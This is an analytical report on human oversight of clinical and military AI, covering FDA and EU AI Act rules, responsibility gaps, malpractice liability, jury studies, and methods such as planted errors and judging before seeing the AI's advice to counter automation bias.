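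The fourth condition depends partly on time. A program that predicts a patient's general risk of future heart trouble may qualify, but one that predicts it for the next 24 hours doesn't. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, because they can't weigh other information. The doctor also needs enough detail. In one of the FDA's examples, software uses the patient's records, but not the image itself, to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software still counts as a device because the doctor can't tell which information it used or which factors mattered most.

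The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option to stay outside device rules (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The FDA now says it won't enforce those rules when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. It doesn't say how developers should judge whether only one option is appropriate (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The agency didn't ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

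The change could make shallow review easier, because a doctor who sees one option instead of three only has to agree rather than choose. But the old rule also encouraged makers to pad the list with implausible diagnoses.

According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA removed automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of how software supports a recommendation. They no longer count under the third condition but still appear under the fourth. Little has changed for software that reads images. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports that Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, expects no great effect on traditional radiology AI, although the changes may leave more room for language models that work from text.

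The exemption depends on whether the software enables a doctor to check its recommendation, but nobody has to show that doctors do check it or catch its mistakes. In the Pakistani trial, even physicians with AI training and time to think often missed the AI's mistakes. GigHz notes that the FDA's public list of AI devices leaves out software outside device rules, so outsiders can't easily count the exempt products.

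### What Article 14 requires

Two European laws apply to medical AI. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker declares the product's intended purpose, and most diagnostic software must be assessed by an independent certifier (a "notified body") before it can carry the CE mark. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical tool is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment and is either a medical device or a safety component of one.

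A doctor's review can affect that classification too. Some lawyers have argued that software might not count as a medical device if it only drafts a patient's record for a doctor to confirm, though Legal 500 reports a push towards treating such tools as devices. A promise of review can therefore reduce the scrutiny a product gets, even if the review later becomes a formality.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence,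 training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, although a regulator could read "support" as including it.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system, especially when it makes recommendations. This matters because the power to overrule a system is of little use to someone who has stopped looking for its mistakes. But awareness is a low standard, since a hospital could give its radiologists a yearly talk on automation bias and still not know what share of the software's errors they catch.

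Vara reads the AI Act as requiring a human on the loop, and the text partly supports this reading. Article 14 adjusts oversight to a system's risks and autonomy. It requires people to verify individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watchlist, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The drafters would hardly have needed this special rule if they had wanted a person to check every output of every high-risk system.

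The power to reverse an output "in any particular situation" is harder to reconcile with autonomous reading, because Vara's site monitoring can't identify a single wrongly cleared mammogram. A programme could formally meet the requirement by letting radiologists open any case. Vara's certificate doesn't show whether autonomous reading meets the requirement, because it was issued under device law, and Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical devices.

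None of this applies to weapons, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble says that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI and that national security is the responsibility of member states. The Act will therefore require people who oversee software that detects lung cancer to know about automation bias, but not people who oversee software that recommends targets to an army. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so X-ray software sold to both civilian and army hospitals would still have to meet the Act's requirements.

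### What Europe has delayed, softened or left undecided

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026:

| Rule | Before the change | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Start of Article 14 and other high-risk duties for medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older products that escape those duties unless their design changes significantly | On the market before 2 August 2026 | For medical devices, on the market before 2 August 2028 |
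| Staff knowledge of AI | Organisations ensure a sufficient level, as far as they can | Organisations support its development but needn't guarantee any level |
| Overlap with device law | Both sets of duties apply | The Commission can limit AI Act duties, including Article 14, where device law protects people equally well |

The rule in the second row may matter more than the delay. Under the original cut-off, Vara's autonomous mode, certified in September 2026, would have come under Article 14 in 2027. If Vara puts the mode on the market before August 2028, it may now stay outside Article 14 until the company significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030, which could cover some screening programmes. For other products, the rule gives makers a reason to avoid redesigns that might improve oversight.

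The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit because of the overlap. At present, it would struggle to justify dropping Article 14 on this basis, because the Medical Device Regulation has no comparable article on human oversight. It also cannot limit hospitals' duty under Article 26 to appoint competent overseers, because the list of duties it can limit stops at Article 25.

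Medical devices nearly lost the direct protection of Article 14. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B of the Act (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*). The Act's requirements don't apply directly to products in that section. The Commission would instead have updated device law, "taking into account" the AI Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*. Parliament voted for the move in March 2026, but an expert quoted by Medical Device Network warned that it was unclear how, when or even whether all the requirements would reappear in device law.

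The omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices where they were. MedTech Europe, an industry body that wanted a single set of rules, says the Council, which represents member states, prevailed over Parliament. A single set would spare makers some duplicated paperwork, and it wouldn't weaken human review if device law first gained an equally strong article on it.

The dispute continues in a separate revision of device law. The Council of the EU's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that several member states support limiting how the AI Act applies to devices. On 3 December 2026 Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission for AI rules tailored to devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices,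 according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027.

The same revision could also remove some software from Article 14 by lowering its risk class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment now generally needs assessment by a notified body. Under the Commission's proposal, software that guides care only in non-serious situations could fall into the lowest risk class, in which makers declare their own compliance, according to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*. Such software would not need a notified body's assessment, so it would no longer count as high-risk under the AI Act. Cancer screening software would stay in a higher class, but an app for mild acne might not. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), Parliament's draft changes are unlikely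 to widen the lowest class much.

### Guidelines, payment and state law

A product's approved intended use sets the minimum a clinician must do with it, and other rules can require more. Germany's breast screening programme requires double reading, regardless of what the software's certificate allows. Changing a screening guideline is usually easier than changing a law, so guideline committees may decide when most European women's mammograms no longer need a human reader.

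Professional and international bodies have less direct power. The World Health Organization advises in its guidance that final decisions should remain with humans. Gitau supports this principle but considers it vulnerable to automation bias. Hospitals can adopt the guidance as policy, but it isn't binding on them.

Payment rules can keep physicians reading scans even where no safety rule requires it. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays a fee for a physician's interpretation of a scan, so a practice that let software report alone would generally lose that fee. The incentive is different for eye screening, because American doctors have had a separate billing code for autonomous analysis of retinal photographs since 2021. Payment can also lead clinics to adopt software before the evidence justifies it. In the early 2000s, Medicare began paying extra for mammograms read with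 computer-aided detection, and clinics adopted it widely despite its false alarms. The standard mammogram fee now includes the software, whether or not the clinic uses it.

A few US states regulate human review of AI in health care. Since September 2025, a Texas law has allowed practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates. In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write messages about a patient's health must either have a licensed professional read them first or add a disclaimer. California insurers can't let AI alone decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health phases out the physician's prior approval.

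### How a clinic can drop a reader legally

A hypothetical American clinic screens 20,000 women a year for breast cancer. US mammography rules require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram, but this clinic has always used two. The first radiologist finds 100 cancers a year, and the second finds ten more. The clinic then buys FDA-cleared detection software and ends the second reading.

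The software marks seven of the ten cancers that the second radiologist would have caught. The first radiologist accepts four of those marks and dismisses the other three as false alarms. The clinic now misses six cancers a year that it used to find. It saves about 170 hours of reading, at 30 seconds per mammogram.

The clinic has broken no rule by ending the second reading of its mammograms. One radiologist still reads every image, as the software's intended use requires. The second reading was the clinic's own policy, and it can end that policy without the FDA's permission. The clinic's fee per mammogram stays the same, so it keeps the money it saves on the second radiologist. In Germany's screening programme, the same decision would violate the requirement for two readers.

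The clinic could cite ScreenTrustCAD, which had good results for AI with one radiologist, but in that study a consensus meeting considered the AI's flags. At the clinic, one person can dismiss the software's mark in seconds. The software might also find cancers that both radiologists used to miss, which could leave patients better off. The clinic wouldn't necessarily know whether they were, because the audit that US rules require follows up women whose mammograms looked suspicious and includes missed cancers only if the clinic later learns of them.

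## Who is responsible when the reviewer could not have caught the error

A radiologist who signs a report or an officer who approves a strike is an obvious person to blame if the decision turns out to be wrong, but blaming them may be unfair. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains that people are usually held responsible only if they know the relevant facts and are free to choose between alternatives in light of them. A reviewer whose oversight is nominal may have the formal power to say no, but lacks the knowledge that would give them a reason to.

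In an invented case, software recommends striking a building as an enemy command post, and an officer has 30 seconds to review the recommendation. The procedure requires the officer to compare the coordinates with the database, check that the image shows the right building and look for it on the no-strike list. The officer makes all three checks, sees nothing on the screen to suggest that the building is anything else, and approves the strike. The building has been a clinic for two years, and 12 people die.

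### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias argues that for ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible. Operators can learn from it how the machine will behave, which gives them control. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and no operator chose it. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody has enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it does.

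Matthias also discusses software that detects lung cancer in biopsy images. In a footnote, Matthias rejects the idea that an expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the software was meant for places without experts. Hospitals with experts now buy diagnostic software too, so it has become common for an expert to verify the diagnoses and take responsibility for them.

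The argument only partly applies to most current medical AI. Developers usually freeze the model's parameters before release, so they can measure how often it makes mistakes, even if they can't predict which scans it will get wrong. A company that sells a product with a known error rate, or a hospital that buys one, can reasonably be asked to justify that choice.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to a future autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have warned buyers about the risk, and they can't control what a learning system later chooses. The commander sent the aircraft but didn't choose that target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are too young to bear responsibility.

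Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. Using these weapons would therefore wrong either the victims, if nobody were responsible, or the officer who took the blame without having had control. Sparrow thought human approval would avoid the problem for a time, but a version of it could remain even when a person made the final decision. For example, a fighter pilot might rely on a display in which AI had already labelled each aircraft as friend or foe. The officer who approved the strike on the clinic is in much the same position.

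### Why someone may still be answerable

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) reply that the adults who arm child soldiers are plainly responsible for the killings that follow. They compare weapons to bridges. Regulators set a required level of reliability, engineers build to it, and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because one of them failed, that person is to blame, but perhaps nobody is to blame if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge.

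They accept that a robot weapon could also kill civilians without anyone being to blame. But this is permissible only if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than human soldiers would, and that risk is as low as the technology allows. They also separate blame from compensation. A drug company may owe money to a patient who suffers a rare side effect, even if it was right to sell the drug.

A useful test, in the clinic as well as in war, is whether a feasible check would have prevented more errors. Suppose that 3% of strikes planned without AI hit civilians by mistake, and that software with a 30-second human check lowers this to 2%. If another minute and a web search would have lowered it to 1%, the person who set the 30-second limit has a lot to explain. If no feasible check would have helped, the deaths may be nobody's fault. The test works only if someone has measured these rates.

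Other replies focus on the commanders. Himmelreich (2019) argues that they have control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm, and Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that some person is almost always responsible for the decision to deploy them. These are good arguments about control but weaker ones about knowledge, because a commander may choose to use a system without having been told how often it fails.

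Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, distributes responsibility across the whole chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept a "blank check" of responsibility in advance. That would give the person a strong reason to ask about error rates before agreeing. But Sparrow's worry about unfairness remains if subordinates hide those rates or the person can't realistically refuse.

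Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, distinguishes a true gap from the "problem of many hands", in which a group is responsible even though it seems unfair to blame any one member. The clinic looks more like a problem of many hands. An analyst didn't update the record, a developer didn't build a warning for old data, and a commander allowed 30 seconds. The officer's innocence doesn't absolve the institution that arranged the work this way.

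Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that commanders may also do wrong by refusing to use AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm.

### The moral crumple zone

The person closest to a failure may get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame when a larger system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

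One example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning then sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus had already started replacing the sensors on that model, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

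The autopilot had met its certification requirements, because it only had to hand over control properly. Elish argues that the pilots were therefore the only part of the system that could officially have failed. Radiologists are in a similar position when regulators clear imaging software on the condition that a radiologist reads the whole scan.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian. The car's automatic emergency braking was also off. The driver had been looking down, so some blame was fair. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors never charged Uber.

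Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused six massive overdoses, and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits. Elish notes that the technician had no way of knowing about the fault, that the machine had clearly not worked as designed, and that the publicity followed months of inquiry. A radiologist who misses an AI error may find it harder to shift the blame, because software with a known error rate can be wrong while working as designed.

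*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in current AI, where providers disclaim responsibility for harm and having a "human in the loop" moves liability to users. In its example, a chatbot recommends an unsafe medicine, and the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake is blamed.

The armed forces have sometimes cleared the operator, as US Central Command did with the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. That was probably fair to the crew, but clearing the operator doesn't make anyone else answer for the design or the training.

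### What the law would make of the strike on the clinic

International law offers several ways to hold someone responsible for the strike:

| Who might be responsible | What an accuser must show | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer, for a war crime | Intent to attack civilians or, in some courts, recklessness | Not guilty, because the officer believed the building was a command post | The officer ignored a warning that the record was out of date |
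| The commander, for a subordinate's crime | A subordinate committed a crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Not guilty, because the officer committed no crime | Officers routinely approved targets they knew to be doubtful, and the commander let them |
| The commander, for their own decisions | The commander intended the harm or knowingly took an unlawful risk | Hard to prove | Tests had shown the commander that 30-second checks missed most errors |
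| The state | Its forces broke the law of war, for example by not doing everything feasible to verify the target | Possibly responsible | The state shows that no better check was feasible |

Command responsibility, in the second row, makes commanders liable for crimes committed by people under them, not for every mistake. If the officer is innocent because the review was only nominal, the commander has no crime to answer for. The commander can't be liable for a crime by the software either, because software can't commit one. Just Security describes a related uncertainty about the drone swarm sent after a scattered tank formation. If the swarm attacked unlawfully, it is unclear whether command responsibility would apply to the commander who had approved the original target.

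A military court could also punish negligence that falls short of a war crime. But an officer who followed the procedure would have a strong defence, and the court would have to look at whoever wrote the procedure.

State responsibility fits the clinic best because it doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including failures spread across several offices. UN investigators used the standard of feasible verification in their finding on the school in Minab. The state may therefore owe compensation even if nobody is morally to blame. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls this kind of mismatch between legal and moral responsibility an accountability gap. Enforcement is difficult because victims usually need another state to bring the claim and a court with the power to hear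 it.

### When the harmed person is a patient

Suppose a radiologist signs an AI-drafted report after 30 seconds, as the hospital's daily target requires, and the report omits a tumour. Liability under malpractice law depends on whether the care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and whether that caused the injury, not on whether the radiologist meant any harm.

If most competent radiologists would have missed the tumour, a negligence claim against the radiologist should fail. If an ordinary reading would have revealed it, having to meet the hospital's reading target is a poor defence, because a tighter schedule does not reduce the radiologist's duty to the patient. A court can therefore hold the radiologist liable for the error even if the pace set by someone else contributed to it.

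The patient may also sue the hospital. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence and, in many American states, also for their own, such as introducing software without testing it. A claim against the hospital is less straightforward when the radiologist works for an independent practice.

A plaintiff suing the software's maker for product liability would have to show a defect, such as an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. The maker can reply that its instructions told the radiologist to review the whole scan. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product.

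### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' judgments. They gave more than 1,300 people two invented malpractice cases, one involving a missed brain bleed and the other a missed abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports these results for the brain bleed:

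| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed, with no mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The radiologist and the AI both missed it | 50% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |
| Both missed it, and jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong | About 33% |

Disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right made the radiologist look considerably worse. This has some basis, since the AI's success suggests the bleed was visible. But jurors see only the case that went wrong, not the false alarms the same radiologist correctly dismissed. A juror who knew how often such flags are false might be more forgiving of someone who rejected one.

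Suppose 5% of a certain kind of flag are real. A radiologist who dismisses 100 of them misses five patients, any of whom could have a strong legal case, while accepting all 100 sends 95 people for unnecessary tests, and few of them will sue. Accepting the flags may be the right medical choice if the disease is dangerous and the test is harmless, but fear of a lawsuit pushes doctors to accept them even when it isn't. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the cost of disagreeing is "too high" and that patients bear the burden of the extra tests.

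A wrong "normal" result could also encourage doctors to defer to the AI. Jurors were slightly less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed than when there was no AI, although chance could explain the difference. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, in which doctors who followed AI advice to give nonstandard treatment also appeared safer from lawsuits than many people assume.

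Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work matters by having 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Of 142 participants, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. Of the other 140, 74 (52.9%) did so when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

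A hospital might therefore introduce a second reading for legal protection. The patient in the story was harmed either way, so the experiment doesn't show that two readings catch more bleeds. It also doesn't show whether the effect comes from reading twice or from forming an opinion before seeing the AI's.

Real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury. But lawyers negotiate settlements partly by predicting what a jury would do. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* cites research finding that the average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim every seven years, or every 100,000 imaging studies.

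### Makers who accept liability, and Europe's new rules

When no clinician reads the image, the maker can't blame one for missing the error. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for its eye-screening system when clinics use it as instructed, and it carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has also argued that developers of autonomous AI should be liable for its failures. Liability gives the company that can improve the software a financial reason to do so. However, the company's promise doesn't cover a clinic that uses the system on the wrong patients, and it doesn't help a patient who never learns that the result was wrong.

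Makers of assistive software usually leave the final responsibility with the doctor. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes that harder for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent.

The directive also helps patients with evidence. A court can order the maker to disclose what it knows if the patient has a plausible claim. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient shows that this is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates.

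The most important rule for human review is that when a defective product and a doctor's mistake together harm a patient, the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. The maker may still recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital, but it can no longer escape liability to the patient by arguing that a radiologist should have caught the error.

A wrong result still isn't automatically a defect. The FDA authorised IDx-DR knowing that it would miss some disease. A European court would have to decide how much safety people were entitled to expect, which is close to Simpson and Müller's question about required reliability.

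### Who can get into court

A patient can usually request medical records, hire an expert and sue, and doesn't need a government's permission to begin. But the records may include the signed report without the AI's draft, and many American states keep hospitals' internal quality reviews out of court.

People harmed in war have far fewer options. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, victims' families sued the United States and companies involved in building the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims, including the product liability claims against the companies, because American law bars suits arising from combat. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice by agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

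The families had a state willing to bring their case, and the ship's data tapes recorded what its instruments showed. Someone whose house was hit after a 30-second review might have neither a willing state nor such a record. American service members and their families generally can't sue their own government over deaths in service, which rules out most claims over friendly fire.

### The records that would show who was at fault

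If a log records only the officer's name and the time of approval, the officer is the obvious person to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation and decision to the action and its effects. For the reviewer to be judged fairly, the chain would also have to show what they could have known at the time.

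For a medical scan, the hospital would need to keep:

- the original AI output, the software version and the operating point
- what the radiologist saw, in what order and for how long
- any edits, and any warnings the radiologist dismissed
- the number of scans waiting and the hospital's target for the day
- the later diagnosis, linked to the original scan

For a military target, the record would need to include the age and source of each piece of intelligence, any alerts, the alternatives the software ranked lower and the time available for review. It should also show who set the time limit and who could waive a warning. Investigators would also need evidence from the site.

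Incident reports have to record what the AI did even when a person made the final decision. American rules already require device makers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. But if a radiologist signs an AI-written draft that omits a tumour, the hospital may record an ordinary missed diagnosis and never report the software. A useful report would state what the AI produced, whether the radiologist changed it and whether the same kind of error affected other patients.

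The Senate's defence bill would require reports of failures and near misses for autonomous weapons. Targeting software such as Maven would need similar reports, including cases in which a reviewer stopped a wrong strike. Some details would have to stay classified, but investigators outside the chain of command could examine them and give families a public account of what failed. Otherwise, the force that wrote the procedure also decides whether it was to blame.

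## Ways of keeping human review effective

Before anything goes wrong, as well as after, an institution can ask what a reviewer is able to know and do. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which an exhausted person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. According to Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer can recognise an error only if a sign of it is available and they notice it and interpret it correctly. They include time among the things an organisation has to supply.

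A weakness in any part of human review limits the benefit of improving the other parts. Suppose a sign of the error is available in 90% of cases, and reviewers notice 70% of those signs, correctly interpret 90% of the ones they notice, and act on 80% of the errors they recognise. They would correct about 45% of the machine's errors. Noticing every available sign would raise that only to about 65%.

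### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If reviewers record their judgement before seeing the AI's advice, the advice can't influence that judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 laypeople in Spain, who judged three defendants from witness statements. A fake AI gave wrong advice on the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the advice, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.

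The benefit of judging first mostly disappeared once that group saw the wrong advice and could respond to it. Only 43% then gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that chance could explain. Those who judged first also did without good advice. In the two cases where the AI was right, 35% of them got both right, compared with 63% of those who had seen the advice. An organisation would therefore gain more by keeping the reviewer's first opinion and sending disagreements to a third person than by letting the reviewer quietly replace that opinion.

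Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no advantage in having doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. In their trial with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4, doctors who judged first scored 82% on average and those who started with the AI scored 85%, a difference that was not significant. Both did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial is better evidence about overall accuracy than about resistance to bad advice. The AI, which received the doctors' answers along with the case, also seemed to anchor on them, despite an instruction to analyse the case independently first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep the doctor's answer from the AI, as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.

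Methods that force people to think before accepting advice don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such methods failed to reduce bias. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the most effective versions also tend to frustrate people. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, those who had to give a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice found the advice less useful.

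### Sending each case to the machine or to a person

If people and AI combine their opinions badly, a hospital could divide the work between them instead. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the large chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this in a 2025 editorial. In one version, described in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

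*AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* used simulations to compare four ways of dividing liver-cancer screening between AI and radiologists. The best one cut the radiologists' workload by 54.5% without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity. But such simulations usually assume that doctors read the cases the software sends them just as they would without the software.

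Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute breathing failure. The software assessed three possible causes for each patient. For one group it showed every prediction, and for the other it hid the doubtful ones and displayed a message that it "defers to you". These are the results for the doubtful predictions, nearly all of which were wrong:

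| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all the clinicians had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Results in a hospital would probably be worse, because the researchers used known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and a hospital doesn't have those when the patient arrives. Sending the case to a doctor with no AI output might avoid the misunderstanding, but the doctor would still know that the software had passed the case on.

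### Evidence that the reviewer can check

An explanation gives a reviewer more to check than a verdict alone, but explanations often just make advice more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which explanations didn't help them recognise that an AI was biased.

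Citations can mislead in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, looked at an AI's answer with its sources, and then decided whether to change their own. The AI raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, though, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the cases with convincing sources may have been harder.

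Explanations seem to work when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. A radiologist can check a box around a suspected nodule by looking inside it, but checking a fluent paragraph on why the lungs are clear means reading the whole scan. For a military target, the date of the newest image would be more useful than a well-written case for the strike.

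Warnings about doubtful output can also help, as the traffic-light signals did for doctors using ChatGPT, but only if whatever generates the warnings doesn't make the same mistake as the AI.

The wording of AI advice also matters. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI. Targeting software could similarly report "vehicle with a long tube on its roof" and let the analyst decide whether it is a launcher. This change is easy to make, but it may also reduce the influence of correct advice.

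### Planting errors

Many airports project pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats more common, gives screeners regular feedback and measures their performance. Rarity matters because people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

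A hospital could plant AI errors in the same way. If its software makes one serious error in 3,000 scans and a radiologist reads 100 scans a day, one planted error a day would make errors about 30 times as common. The hospital could also estimate what share of errors the radiologist catches, a figure hospitals now lack. If the radiologist caught 40 of the first 50 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that type would probably be between 67% and 89%.

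*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. The experts objected to 44% of the errors and to 10% of the correct outputs. At these rates, reversing every output they objected to would reduce total errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about 19% of cases.

Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a test with planted errors measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The test also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed error as a signal that the reviewer needs a break, other work or retraining. They warn that managers may use the same data for workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming for a good score instead of a careful review. The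 hospital also needs a reliable way to remove each planted error before the report leaves the department.

### More time, or a second reviewer who works blind

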